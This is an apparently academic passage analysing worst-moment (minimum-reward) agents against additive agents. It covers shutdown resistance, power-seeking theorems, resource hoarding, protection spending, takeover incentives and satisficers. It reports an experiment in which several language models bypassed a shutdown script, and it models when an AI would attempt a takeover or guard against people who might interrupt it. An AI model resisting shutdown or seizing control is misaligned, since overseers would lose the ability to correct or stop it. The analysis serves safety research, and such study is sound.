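The best room has a lower reward than the start, the corridor and shutdown only if the three rooms have the three lowest rewards of all six states. There are 20 ways to choose three states out of six, so this has probability 1/20, or 3/60. In the remaining cases, the start, the corridor and shutdown are equally likely to be lowest, so each has probability 19/60. The probability is therefore 0.317 that the agent strictly prefers to continue, 0.367 that it strictly prefers to shut down, and 0.317 that it is indifferent. If it tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent, it continues 47.5% of the time.

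An additive agent with discount factor γ falls between these cases. It continues if d is less than (1 − γ)·c + γ·m, which happens with probability 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 0.725 when γ is 0.9 and approaches 0.75 as γ approaches 1.

Most of the difference comes from the corridor. Without it, the agent can go straight to any room, so the theorem about copied paths applies and continuing beats shutdown. A longer corridor favours shutdown because it gives the agent more chances to receive a low reward.

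| Corridor states | Prefers continuing | Prefers shutdown | Indifferent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.367 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.243 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.834 | 0.083 |

The long-run-average agent continues with probability 0.75 in every row. Extra rooms affect it much more than they affect the worst-moment agent. With n rooms it continues with probability n/(n + 1), which approaches certainty. With one corridor state, the worst-moment agent's probability of strictly preferring to continue is

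1/3 − 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

which never reaches 1/3, because even an unlimited choice of rooms can't make up for a bad corridor.

A worst-moment agent has less reason to keep its options open when it must pass through unknown states to use them. Turner and colleagues define a state's *power* as roughly the average reward an agent could get from then on, taken over many reward functions. They leave out the state's own reward, which the agent can no longer change. On this measure, the corridor has a power of 0.75 and shutdown has 0.5. Leaving that reward out is harmless when rewards are summed, but under the minimum, the corridor's reward caps the agent's score whatever comes later. If we include it, the average lowest reward is 0.45 through the corridor and still 0.5 in shutdown.

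These probabilities depend heavily on assuming that rewards are independent and evenly spread. If every working state scored above 0.6 and shutdown scored 0, every worst-moment agent would prefer to continue. The example also leaves out chance and doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice for the outcome it prefers. The example's most arbitrary feature is probably that it has one shutdown state and three rooms.

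### How little the counting predicts

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks this last feature by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland, which the agent can wander around but never leave. Each Dreamland state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do by staying in the world, and Turner and colleagues' theorem then favours entering Dreamland. Designers could apparently solve the shutdown problem by representing shutdown as a large network of states.

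The corridor example changes in the same way. If we replace shutdown with three permanent states and let the agent go straight to any of them, the long-run-average agent's probability of continuing falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The worst-moment agent's probability of strictly preferring to continue falls from 0.317 to 0.08.

A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but points out that a defender who makes it gives up the method of counting states. Once they grant that Dreamland's many dull states don't make it attractive, they can't argue that shutdown is unattractive because it is only one state.

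He also argues that shuffling rewards is little help in predicting what any actual agent will do. An agent that gives shutdown a reward of 3 and every other state at most 2 will shut down. Most shufflings of those rewards would make it continue, but it acts on the rewards it has. The number of such shufflings would matter if training could easily have produced one of them instead, and showing this requires evidence about how people train agents. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the point with an agent who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most shufflings of the correct moral values, helping her is not the best option, but this is no reason to expect a fairly decent agent to attack her.

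Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems therefore seem most useful as a warning about agents whose goals we know almost nothing about.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more general version of the thesis. Earlier theorems assume a discounted sum of rewards, but Tarsney allows any utility function over the final outcomes of a finite decision. In his framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. If one action makes available every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to choose the action with more lotteries. If the larger set extends the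 smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose that action.

Survival gives an agent more power in this sense if it could stay on, do nothing, and produce the same result as shutdown. It is doubtful that a worst-moment agent could do this, because it still receives rewards while idle, and one of those rewards might be its lowest yet.

Tarsney's random utilities also differ from the random rewards in the corridor example. He assumes that every shuffling of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, and that almost no agent values all outcomes equally. In the corridor example, one worst-moment agent in six gives all four histories the same score, because the start has the lowest reward. Tarsney's results therefore apply when we don't know how an agent scores whole histories, but may not apply when we don't know how it scores moments.

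Even under his own conditions, Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1 prefers to rule out the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0 prefers to promote the good one, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which kind of power is greater therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent is happy with.

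The prediction is stronger when near-absolute power is within reach, because most agents that maximise expected utility would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney adds that such power may not tempt an agent that already expects to do very well, or one that would have to give up a lot to get it. Power is also of limited use to a worst-moment agent, because it can't raise the agent's score above the value of its worst moment so far.

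Gallow is more sceptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases its choices towards leaving less to chance, preserving its current desires, and allowing more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and improve itself first. The bias towards allowing more choices comes closest to a desire to stay on, but an act can allow more choices without making the agent more likely to survive.

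Tests on language models give more direct evidence, though only about particular systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the shutdown and kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared.

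Thorstad finds the original behaviour unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. A list of problems resembles an additive goal, because an agent that stops early loses the credit for every remaining problem. It would lose nothing by stopping if only its worst answer counted. But nobody knows whether these models were maximising either kind of score.

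### Scoring the time after shutdown

The design of the scoring rule predicts whether an agent will resist shutdown better than a count of states does. If scoring stops at shutdown, a worst-moment agent's score is the lowest reward it has received so far. Continuing can lower that score but can never raise it, so shutting down immediately is never worse than continuing.

This removes the reason to resist shutdown, but it creates a reason to stop work. If the household robot has had an hour worth 9 and expects the next to be worth 6, it strictly prefers to shut down before that hour starts and would press its own button if it could. Its owner would have trouble keeping it on.

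Whether an additive agent resists shutdown depends on the sign of its rewards. Suppose a day's rewards are 9, 4 and 6. Stopping after the first hour scores 9 and finishing the day scores 19, so the agent resists an early shutdown. If the designer subtracts 10 from every reward, the rewards become −1, −6 and −4. Stopping now scores −1 and finishing scores −11, so the agent would choose to stop. A worst-moment agent would choose to stop early in both cases, because stopping scores 9 instead of 4 before the change and −1 instead of −6 after it.

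A programmer might instead represent shutdown as a permanent state with a reward of 0. This doesn't affect an additive agent, because adding zeros doesn't change the total. But if a worst-moment agent's other rewards are all positive, the 0 becomes its lowest reward, so shutdown goes from its best option to its worst.

| Agent | Scoring stops at shutdown | Shutdown scores 0 for ever |
| --- | --- | --- |
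| Additive, positive rewards | resists | resists |
| Additive, negative rewards | wants shutdown | wants shutdown |
| Worst-moment, positive rewards | never resists, may want shutdown | resists |
| Worst-moment, negative rewards | never resists, may want shutdown | never resists, may want shutdown |

A programmer who switched an existing system from the sum to the minimum could therefore create resistance to shutdown just by leaving the zeros in place.

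More generally, suppose the agent receives a reward of d in every hour after shutdown. Let h be its lowest reward so far and m the highest minimum reward it can secure by continuing. If outcomes are certain, the agent compares min(h, d) with min(h, m), so it resists shutdown only if d is below both h and m. If h is 9 and m is 6, it resists a shutdown worth 4 but prefers a shutdown worth 8 to continuing. If it has already had an hour worth 3, its score is 3 whether it continues or accepts either shutdown, so it is indifferent.

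When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs the certain effect of shutdown against the risk of something worse. Suppose the minimum so far, h, is 9, shutdown is worth 4, and continuing will keep the minimum at 9 unless an accident lowers it to 1. The agent resists shutdown if the chance of an accident is below 5/8 and accepts it if the chance is higher.

A long job can make a worst-moment agent easier to switch off. The risky policy from the earlier comparison earns 10 each hour, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance each hour of earning 0. A worst-moment robot that can only follow this policy, and has earned 10 every hour so far, resists a shutdown worth 4 when it has 915 hours or fewer left. With more time left, it prefers shutdown because an accident is too likely over that many hours. An additive robot resists shutdown however long the job is, and it loses more from shutdown when the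 job is longer.

Scoring the robot by its worst moment also means that a smaller penalty can deter resistance. Suppose 101 hours remain and shutdown is worth 4 in each of them. The robot could instead spend one hour blocking the button, which a penalty makes worth only 3, and then get 100 hours worth 9 each. The additive robot compares 903 with 404 and blocks the button. It would allow shutdown only if the penalty made the first hour worth less than −496. If no earlier hour was worth less than 4, the worst-moment robot compares 3 with 4 and lets its owner switch it off. But the penalty has no effect once the robot has had an hour worth 3 or less, and it works only if the reward function can detect the resistance.

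### Removing the preference for a longer or shorter life

Designers usually want an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Thorstad describes how the philosopher Elliott Thornley made this precise. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what would follow.

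One assumption is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. The penalty for blocking the button works by breaking this assumption. Without such a penalty, both the additive and the worst-moment agent normally fail Thornley's second condition, because each ranks every pair of histories and rarely ranks shutdown and continuing as exactly equal.

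No single shutdown reward fixes this. If the running minimum is 9 and the agent can secure a 6 by continuing, it is indifferent between continuing and shutting down when shutdown is worth exactly 6. In another room where it can secure only a 5, it would prefer to shut down for the same reward. The worst-moment agent is always indifferent when its running minimum is already lower than any reward it could get from shutdown or further work, but then it has no reason to do good work either.

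Thornley proposes removing preferences between histories of different lengths. The agent ranks two four-hour days, or two eight-hour days, but has no preference between a four-hour day and an eight-hour one. This lack of preference differs from indifference. Suppose both days have a lowest reward of 4. A worst-moment agent is indifferent between them, but if the longer day's lowest reward rises to 5, it prefers the longer day and has a reason to protect it. Thornley's agent still has no preference after the improvement. It therefore leaves some pairs of histories unranked, which violates completeness. Thornley adds a condition, *neutrality*, which is roughly that the agent won't give up reward to make its history longer or shorter.

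A designer could limit either scoring rule to comparing histories of the same length. The sign of the rewards would then stop mattering to an additive agent, because adding 10 to each hour's reward raises every four-hour total by 40 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The worst-moment agent would lose its reason to quit while its score was high. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a related method, which reduces the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length so that the agents learn to vary it. Thorstad argues that such solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system worse at its work. Thorstad also argues that designers need better evidence of how much capable agents would resist shutdown before they can tell whether that loss is worth accepting.

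## Does a worst-moment agent gather resources?

A worst-moment agent has little reason to sacrifice reward now to build up wealth, because the reduced reward may become its lowest. It does have reason to take resources when this requires no sacrifice, and it may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself against bad moments. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how such an agent would save, starting when several asked what Rawls's maximin principle would imply if the worst-off group were a generation.

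### Saving and spending

Suppose an agent starts with wealth of 100 and has 100 steps. At each step it consumes some of its wealth and gets a reward equal to the amount it consumes. The rest grows by 5% before the next step.

An undiscounted additive agent consumes nothing for 99 steps and everything at the last, for a total of 100 × 1.05⁹⁹, or about 12,500. Its lowest reward is 0. A worst-moment agent consumes the same amount, c, at every step. To consume c after t steps of growth, it has to set aside c/1.05ᵗ at the start, so the most it can afford satisfies

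c·(1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + … + 1/1.05⁹⁹) = 100

The bracket comes to about 20.84, so c is about 4.80 and the total is only 480. The agent's wealth never rises above 100 and is still about 52 with 15 steps left.

The additive agent's behaviour depends on the discount factor and on how reward rises with consumption.

| Objective | First consumption | Last consumption | Highest wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
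| Sum, γ = 1 | 0 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Sum, γ = 1, reward is the logarithm of consumption | 1 | 125 | 990 |
| Sum, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Minimum | 4.80 | 4.80 | 100 |
| Discounted minimum, γ = 0.9 | 0.02 | 690 | 3,600 |

If reward equals consumption, the additive agent waits when 1.05·γ is above 1 and spends everything at once when it is below 1. An impatient additive agent therefore holds fewer resources than a worst-moment agent. The usual picture of additive agents as hoarders applies only to patient ones.

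In the last row, discounting makes a worst-moment agent save more for the future, the opposite of what a designer might hope. Discounting shrinks late rewards, so the agent has to save to keep them from becoming the minimum. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* gives the extreme case of a father who applies a discounted minimum to an endless line of descendants, and so consumes nothing and leaves everything to the remote future.

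### When the minimum forbids saving

Kenneth Arrow (1973) and Partha Dasgupta (1974) studied an economy like this one, but without a last step. Suga and Udagawa (2007) write out the model in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*. If the wealth left after consumption grows by a factor g each step, an agent with wealth k can consume at most k·(g − 1)/g at every step forever. Here that is about 4.76, and the remaining 95.24 grows back to 100. The first generation is the worst off because no ancestors left it anything, so saving more would lower the score, and its descendants' gains would not count.

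"No saving" therefore means no net saving. The agent still has to replace what it uses up, which sometimes takes a lot of investment. If the population is growing, each generation must also provide capital for the newcomers. An economy that lives partly on oil can keep consumption steady, under suitable conditions, by investing the profits from the oil in machines. In a model of this kind, Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long (2007), in *A Mixed Bentham-Rawls Criterion for Intergenerational Equity*, point out that maximizing a discounted sum makes consumption fall towards zero, however small the discount rate, so the worst-moment planner provides better for the distant future.

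Real investments usually bring diminishing returns, so beyond some level of wealth, additional machines cost more to maintain than they produce. Edmund Phelps's *golden rule* identifies the capital stock that allows the highest steady consumption (scientific background to his Nobel Prize, 2006). *A tale of two Rawlsian criteria* (Ha-Huy, 2019) describes the best plans for a planner scored by its worst moment, a result it credits to Arrow, Solow and Calvo. If the planner starts below the golden-rule stock, it keeps its starting stock forever. If it starts above, it can run down the surplus in infinitely many ways, all of which bring the stock toward the golden-rule level.

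### A poor start

Suppose a stock of k produces 20·√k at each step, and the agent divides this between consumption and the next step's stock. The golden-rule stock, which sustains the highest constant consumption, is 100, and it gives consumption of 100 at every step. A worst-moment agent that starts with a stock of 1 produces 20, consumes 19 and puts 1 back at every step.

It could consume much more at every later step by consuming a little less at the first. If it consumed 18 at the first step, its stock would rise to 2 and it could consume about 26 at every later step. If it consumed 10 at the first step, it could consume about 53 from then on. A worst-moment agent rejects both plans because their lowest consumption, 18 and 10, is less than 19.

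*Saving and dissaving under Ramsey-Rawls criterion* (Ha-Huy and Nguyen, 2019) proves that the agent stays poor even when returns at every level of wealth are high enough for the economy to grow without limit. The paper compares this with a discounted sum, under which the agent saves if an extra unit of capital yields more than 1/γ units at the next step. With γ at 0.95 and rewards that rise more slowly as consumption grows, an additive agent with the same stock of 1 would build it up to about 90 and eventually consume nearly 100 at each step.

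Rawls declined to apply plain maximin to saving between generations because he found the result unacceptable, especially for poor countries. Maximin looks better as a restraint on a machine whose goals nobody fully trusts. But it would also stop a household robot from working slowly for one morning to learn where everything is kept, if that morning would be its worst. If the robot had already had an equally bad morning by accident, learning would have no effect on its score, as long as the robot could be sure of doing no worse later.

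### How long is a moment?

Phelps and Riley (1978) found a way for a maximin planner to accumulate capital. In their model the generations overlap, so people who save when young can receive something back when they are old. If the planner scores each whole life, consuming less when young need not make anybody worse off. HET Website gives this as the reason net saving need not be zero.

For an artificial agent, the equivalent choice is how much time one reward covers. Suppose each reward in the 100-step example is the total consumption over ten steps. The agent then waits until the last step of each block to consume, because its wealth grows in the meantime. Each block is worth about 60, up from 48 with steady consumption, and the agent's wealth reaches 155. With a single block of 100 steps, the worst-moment agent behaves exactly like the undiscounted additive one. A designer who scores a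 robot by its worst month instead of its worst hour therefore gives it more reason to invest.

Arrow and Dasgupta instead drew on Rawls's idea that parents care about their children, and included some of the next generation's enjoyment in each generation's welfare. Suga and Udagawa show that consumption then follows a saw-tooth pattern. Suppose wealth doubles in each generation, and each person's welfare is ln(c) plus 0.8 times the logarithm of their child's consumption. Starting with wealth of 100, the best plan alternates between consumption of about 42 and 67 forever.

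The plan's second problem is that the second generation may prefer not to follow it. The first generation saves so that the second can consume 67. But if the second generation considers only itself and its descendants, it prefers to start a new saw-tooth, consuming about 49 and leaving enough for its own child to consume 78. Arrow doubted that such a pattern matched anybody's idea of justice. Calvo later showed that parents can avoid this inconsistency if they care about their children's overall welfare, including the children's feelings for the grandchildren. An artificial agent can also avoid it by remembering the first generation, whose welfare still depends on how much the second consumes.

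### Saving for an uncertain future

Calvo (1977), in *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, defines maximin for risky growth and finds that it leads to at least as much saving as under certainty. This fits the intuition that a cautious agent would save more when it can't be sure how its savings will grow. But an agent that maximizes the expected minimum can save less than it would under certainty.

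Suppose the agent has wealth of 100 and only two steps. If its savings grow by exactly 5%, it saves about 49 at the first step and consumes about 51 at both. If its savings are instead equally likely to shrink to 0.6 times their value or grow to 1.5 times, average growth is still 5%, but the agent saves only 40. It consumes 60 now and either 24 or 60 later, for an expected minimum of 42. An agent that maximised its guaranteed minimum would save 62.5, consume 37.5 now and be certain of at least as much later, but the expected minimum of that plan is only 37.5. The expected-minimum agent saves the amount that suits good growth, because its score will be low after bad growth under either plan.

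The agent may also be unsure how long it will last. *Intergenerational justice when future worlds are uncertain*, by Llavador, Roemer and Silvestre, studies a planner for a humanity that has a fixed chance, p, of going extinct at each date. The planner maximises the expected welfare of the worst-off generation among those that actually live. If the generations share a stock that never grows, the planner makes the same choices as one who maximises a discounted sum with γ equal to 1 − p. In an economy productive enough to make that discounted sum infinite, the planner ignores the risk of extinction and gives every generation the same welfare.

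Both kinds of behaviour appear in the example with 5% growth if we replace the fixed end with a chance p of ending after each step. Consuming 4.76 at every step scores 4.76 whenever the end comes. Consuming everything at once scores 100 if the end follows immediately and 0 otherwise, so its expected minimum is 100·p. The agent therefore lives off its growth when p is below about 4.8% and spends everything at once when p is above that. An agent that expects to be replaced soon may use up its resources at once, even though its objective contains no discount.

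### Resources that cost nothing now

The growth models are about whether an agent will give up something now to have more later. They barely cover resources it can simply take. If the agent in the 100-step example could take another 100 units of resources at the start without any bad consequence, its steady consumption would double to 9.60, so it would take them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model this kind of acquisition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, let the agent's available actions depend on its resources, and score the final state by adding up the regions' values. More resources never reduce what the agent can do, so it takes them unless it has a specific reason not to. It does this even in a region whose condition it doesn't care about, such as one where people live.

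Their model includes plans that use some resources temporarily without using them up, which they call *cheap lunches*. For example, solar panels eventually repay the energy used to build them. The agent in the model can ignore the temporary shortage because only the final state counts. A worst-moment agent can't always ignore it. If building the panels means one hour with a reward of 3 when every other hour would be worth 5, it won't build them. It can have as much reason as any other agent to take a *free lunch*, which needs no outside resources at all, provided that taking the resources doesn't itself produce a low reward.

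When the future is certain, there is also a limit to how much wealth the worst-moment agent can use. If it has already had a reward of 3 and has 100 steps left, it needs wealth of about 63 to keep consuming 3, and any more can't improve its score. For the undiscounted additive agent, every extra unit of wealth at the start adds about 125 to its total reward, however much it already has.

### Paying for protection

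The limit disappears once something could go wrong, because spare resources can then buy protection. Suppose the agent's lowest reward so far is h, and it has an income of y at each of n remaining steps. It can spend x per step on protection, which leaves a reward of y − x. A disaster brings a reward of 0 for one step. Without protection it has probability p at each step, and each unit of spending halves that probability. The expected minimum is

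min(h, y − x) · (1 − p·2⁻ˣ)ⁿ

As long as y − x is at least h, spending doesn't change the first factor and always improves the second. So the agent will spend everything it earns above its lowest reward so far, even if doing so reduces risk only slightly.

With h at 4, y at 9, p at 0.001 and 1,000 steps left, the results are as follows.

| Spending per step | Chance of disaster per step | Expected minimum | Expected sum |
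| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.47 | 8,991 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.43 | 7,996 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 3.53 | 5,999 |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | 3.88 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 64,000 | 2.95 | 3,000 |

The worst-moment agent spends 5 of its 9 units on protection at every step. The additive agent spends none, because a unit of protection is worthwhile to it only if it prevents at least one unit of expected loss, and none does. The first unit would be worthwhile only if a disaster caused a loss of at least 2,000, and the fifth only if the loss were at least 32,000.

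An additive agent has more reason to buy protection when disasters are permanent. If a disaster ended all future income, an early one would lose the agent thousands of units, so it would buy two units of protection at the start and less as the end approached. It would still weigh each purchase against what it gave up, which the worst-moment agent doesn't do until the spending threatens its minimum.

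On very long jobs, the worst-moment agent even accepts a lower minimum in return for safety. In this example, it starts to do so at about 11,500 steps. With 100,000 steps left, it spends about 7.1 units per step on protection and consumes the remaining 1.9. More income would allow more protection, so a worst-moment agent that refuses to invest for growth may still want every resource that can make it safer. Whether this is harmful depends on the kind of protection. A spare battery is harmless, but the agent might also see people who could interrupt it as a source of bad moments and try to protect itself from them.

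### Would it try to take over?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend, which can either cooperate with people for pay or try to seize control of the universe. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources and it thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it cooperative. Forethought therefore proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Its preferred utility function is

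u(w) = 1 − e^(−α·w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how strongly it avoids risk. Utility never exceeds 1, so even the whole universe is worth only 1.

Suppose α is 0.01, a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. It values a takeover attempt at 0.5 and an offer of x dollars at 0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01·x)). It prefers the offer once x reaches about $394, which Forethought converts to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Some affordable offer will work whenever the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than a takeover is to succeed. Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be nearly certain of success, and hopes to make deals with weaker systems first.

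The worst-moment objective caps the value of a takeover in a similar way. Suppose the robot's reward each hour equals the resources it receives. A failed takeover brings a reward of 0, and a successful one takes an hour, during which the robot gets its usual 4. Winning the whole universe can't raise the robot's lowest reward above 4, so a takeover with a 50% chance of success has an expected minimum of 2. A steady wage of about 3.92 with a 51% chance of payment would match this. With the same chance of payment, an additive agent whose rewards were proportional to its resources would want about 98% of what the takeover could win.

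The robot also has a fault that Forethought warns about in AIs that are too risk-averse. Such an AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. An AI with an α of 0.01 cooperates, but one with an α above about 0.07 steals. The worst-moment robot gains nothing from a wage above 4, so it would steal if a theft with the same 99% chance of success brought more than about 2.06 an hour.

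The comparison changes when cooperation leaves the robot exposed to a threat. Suppose the robot is sure of its wage of 4, but in each hour there is a 0.001 chance that somebody cuts its power and gives it a reward of 0. A takeover would remove this danger if it succeeded. Over n hours, the two choices score

4 × 0.999ⁿ for cooperating, and 4 × 0.5 = 2 for a takeover.

The robot cooperates on jobs of up to 692 hours and attempts a takeover on longer ones. A higher wage makes no difference, because the robot can't score more than 4. Forethought's AI would be much easier to satisfy, since it keeps what it has earned before an interruption. At $5 an hour, it has about a 90% chance of collecting $500, an amount it values at 0.99, so it prefers the wage to a takeover, which it values at 0.5.

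The severity of an interruption matters as much as its frequency. If a power cut gave a reward of 3 instead of 0, cooperating would never score below 3, and the robot would cooperate on a job of any length unless its chance of a successful takeover exceeded 75%. Its owner could also reduce the hourly chance of a power cut to 0.0001, which would raise the score for 1,000 hours of cooperation from about 1.5 to 3.6.

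## Is a worst-moment agent a satisficer?

A worst-moment agent acts like a satisficer only after something has gone wrong. From then on, every plan that keeps its reward at or above its lowest so far gets the same score, so it has no reason to look for the best one. Before that, it maximises. Even afterwards, it won't accept a small risk of doing worse, though an ordinary satisficer might.

### What satisficing means

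A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a set threshold. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people have the information or the computing power to find the best option in complicated situations. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. An offer of $25,000 would be better than one of $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. Psychologists call such a threshold an *aspiration level*. Simon (1956) extended the idea to an organism with several needs, which satisfices if it meets all of them at some specified level.

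Simon's procedure picks a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. The search can stop at the first such action, which may save a lot of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. Searching in roughly this way, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each of two positions.

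A worst-moment agent gets no such saving at the start of a task, because it has to find the plan with the highest expected minimum. Simon lists a max-min rule among the demanding "classical" rules he wanted to replace, though he takes the minimum over chance outcomes instead of moments.

### How a bad moment changes the agent

Suppose the household robot has four hours left and can choose among five plans whose results are certain. If the robot's lowest reward so far is h and a plan's lowest reward is m, the day's score is min(h, m).

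| Plan | Next four hours | Total | Score if h = 9 | h = 6 | h = 5 | h = 3 | h = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 28 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5, 9, 9, 9 | 32 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3, 10, 10, 10 | 33 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best plans | | | A | A, B | A, B, C | A to D | all |

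After a good morning, only plan A is best. After an hour worth 3, four of the five plans tie. After an hour worth 1, the robot has no reason to avoid plan E, under which every remaining hour is as bad as the worst one so far.

So the robot may let things get worse, down to the lowest level they have already reached. It doesn't prefer the decline, but its score is no lower if a habit from training or a shortcut in its planning leads it to choose plan E.

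At this point the robot faces Simon's problem, with h as its aspiration level, and can stop searching at the first plan that is sure to stay at or above h. But Simon's seller chooses an acceptance price and can change it later. The robot's threshold is the value of its worst hour so far, so it can only fall. A designer who wants a standard of 6 gets it only if that hour happens to be worth 6.

The two also differ when no plan is completely safe. Simon's procedure may then find no acceptable action, while the worst-moment agent reduces the risk as far as it can, like the robot that spent all its spare income on protection. Suppose h is 4 and the current plan has a 1% chance of an hour worth 0, for an expected minimum of 3.96. A satisficer that requires an expected minimum of at least 3.9 would accept this plan. The worst-moment agent would still prefer a plan that cuts the chance of such an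 hour to 0.1%, because its expected minimum is 3.996.

### Could a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer able to rewrite itself is probably about as dangerous as a maximiser. His satisficer aims for a certain level of expected utility. If it values paperclips and its target is 9, it meets its target once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

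A maximiser yields at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, unless other agents punish maximisers. So if a satisficer could meet its target with a complicated strategy, it could also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to the maximiser. This may be the simplest option when the satisficer can easily rewrite itself.

One reply is that a satisficer already on course to meet its target has no reason to change. That seems right, but it has no reason not to change either. Both options are good enough, so what it does depends on how it breaks ties.

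A commenter on the post found a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to rewrite itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, which raises the expected total to 9, so Sally can meet her target by becoming a maximiser.

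She wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy at the start instead of one action at a time. The only strategy that meets her target includes refusing the 9, so she would adopt that strategy and stick to it. Such an agent behaves as a maximiser when only maximising meets its target, but it can use its ordinary tie-breaker when several strategies are good enough.

Other commenters objected to how Armstrong applies the threshold. An agent that wants an *expected* 9 paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If the designer instead counts at most 9 paperclips, the agent maximises E[min(paperclips, 9)], and the gamble is almost worthless to it. This second agent can't turn into a maximiser because it already is one, with a bounded utility function. Armstrong agreed, and thought the rest of the dispute was about the word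 "satisficer".

The worst-moment agent is of this second kind, because once its running minimum is h, it maximises E[min(h, m)]. If each prize in Sally's game is the reward for one moment, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If h is 10, it refuses the 9 even without a rewrite, and its expected minimum is 9. If h is 9, the prizes of 9 and 10 count the same, so its expected minimum is 8.5 with or without a rewrite.

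The agent may still let a maximiser replace it. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong explains that a satisficer's test only sets a minimum, so the option a maximiser picks will pass if any option does. The same is true here, since a higher m never lowers min(h, m). Even an additive agent is an acceptable replacement if it never goes below h. In the table, an additive agent would pick plan D for its total of 33. Handing control to that agent doesn't lower the robot's score when h is 3, but lowers it from 5 to 3 when h is 5.

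Risk gives the worst-moment agent a reason to build a maximiser. If a tireless helper could cut the 1% chance of a reward of 0 to 0.1%, the robot would build it, as long as building it didn't require an hour with a reward below 4. Another commenter on Armstrong's post worried about helpers that keep gathering resources after the satisficer has what it wanted. The worst-moment robot would have no reason to prevent this unless the helper's later activity could produce a new lowest reward. If the reward measures only the state of the house, the helper could do a lot of damage elsewhere without affecting the reward.

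### Four ways to break a tie

A designer could stop the robot's standards from falling by telling it what to do when plans tie. Each method I consider here has side effects.

One option is *leximin*, which compares the second-worst moments when the worst ones tie. After an hour worth 3, plan A gives a day of (3, 7, 7, 7, 7) and plan D gives (3, 3, 10, 10, 10), so A ranks higher because its second-worst hour is better. A would rank higher whatever the earlier rewards were, because both plans share them and shared rewards don't affect a leximin comparison. The robot therefore ranks its options as if the past had never happened, and it goes on maximising after an accident.

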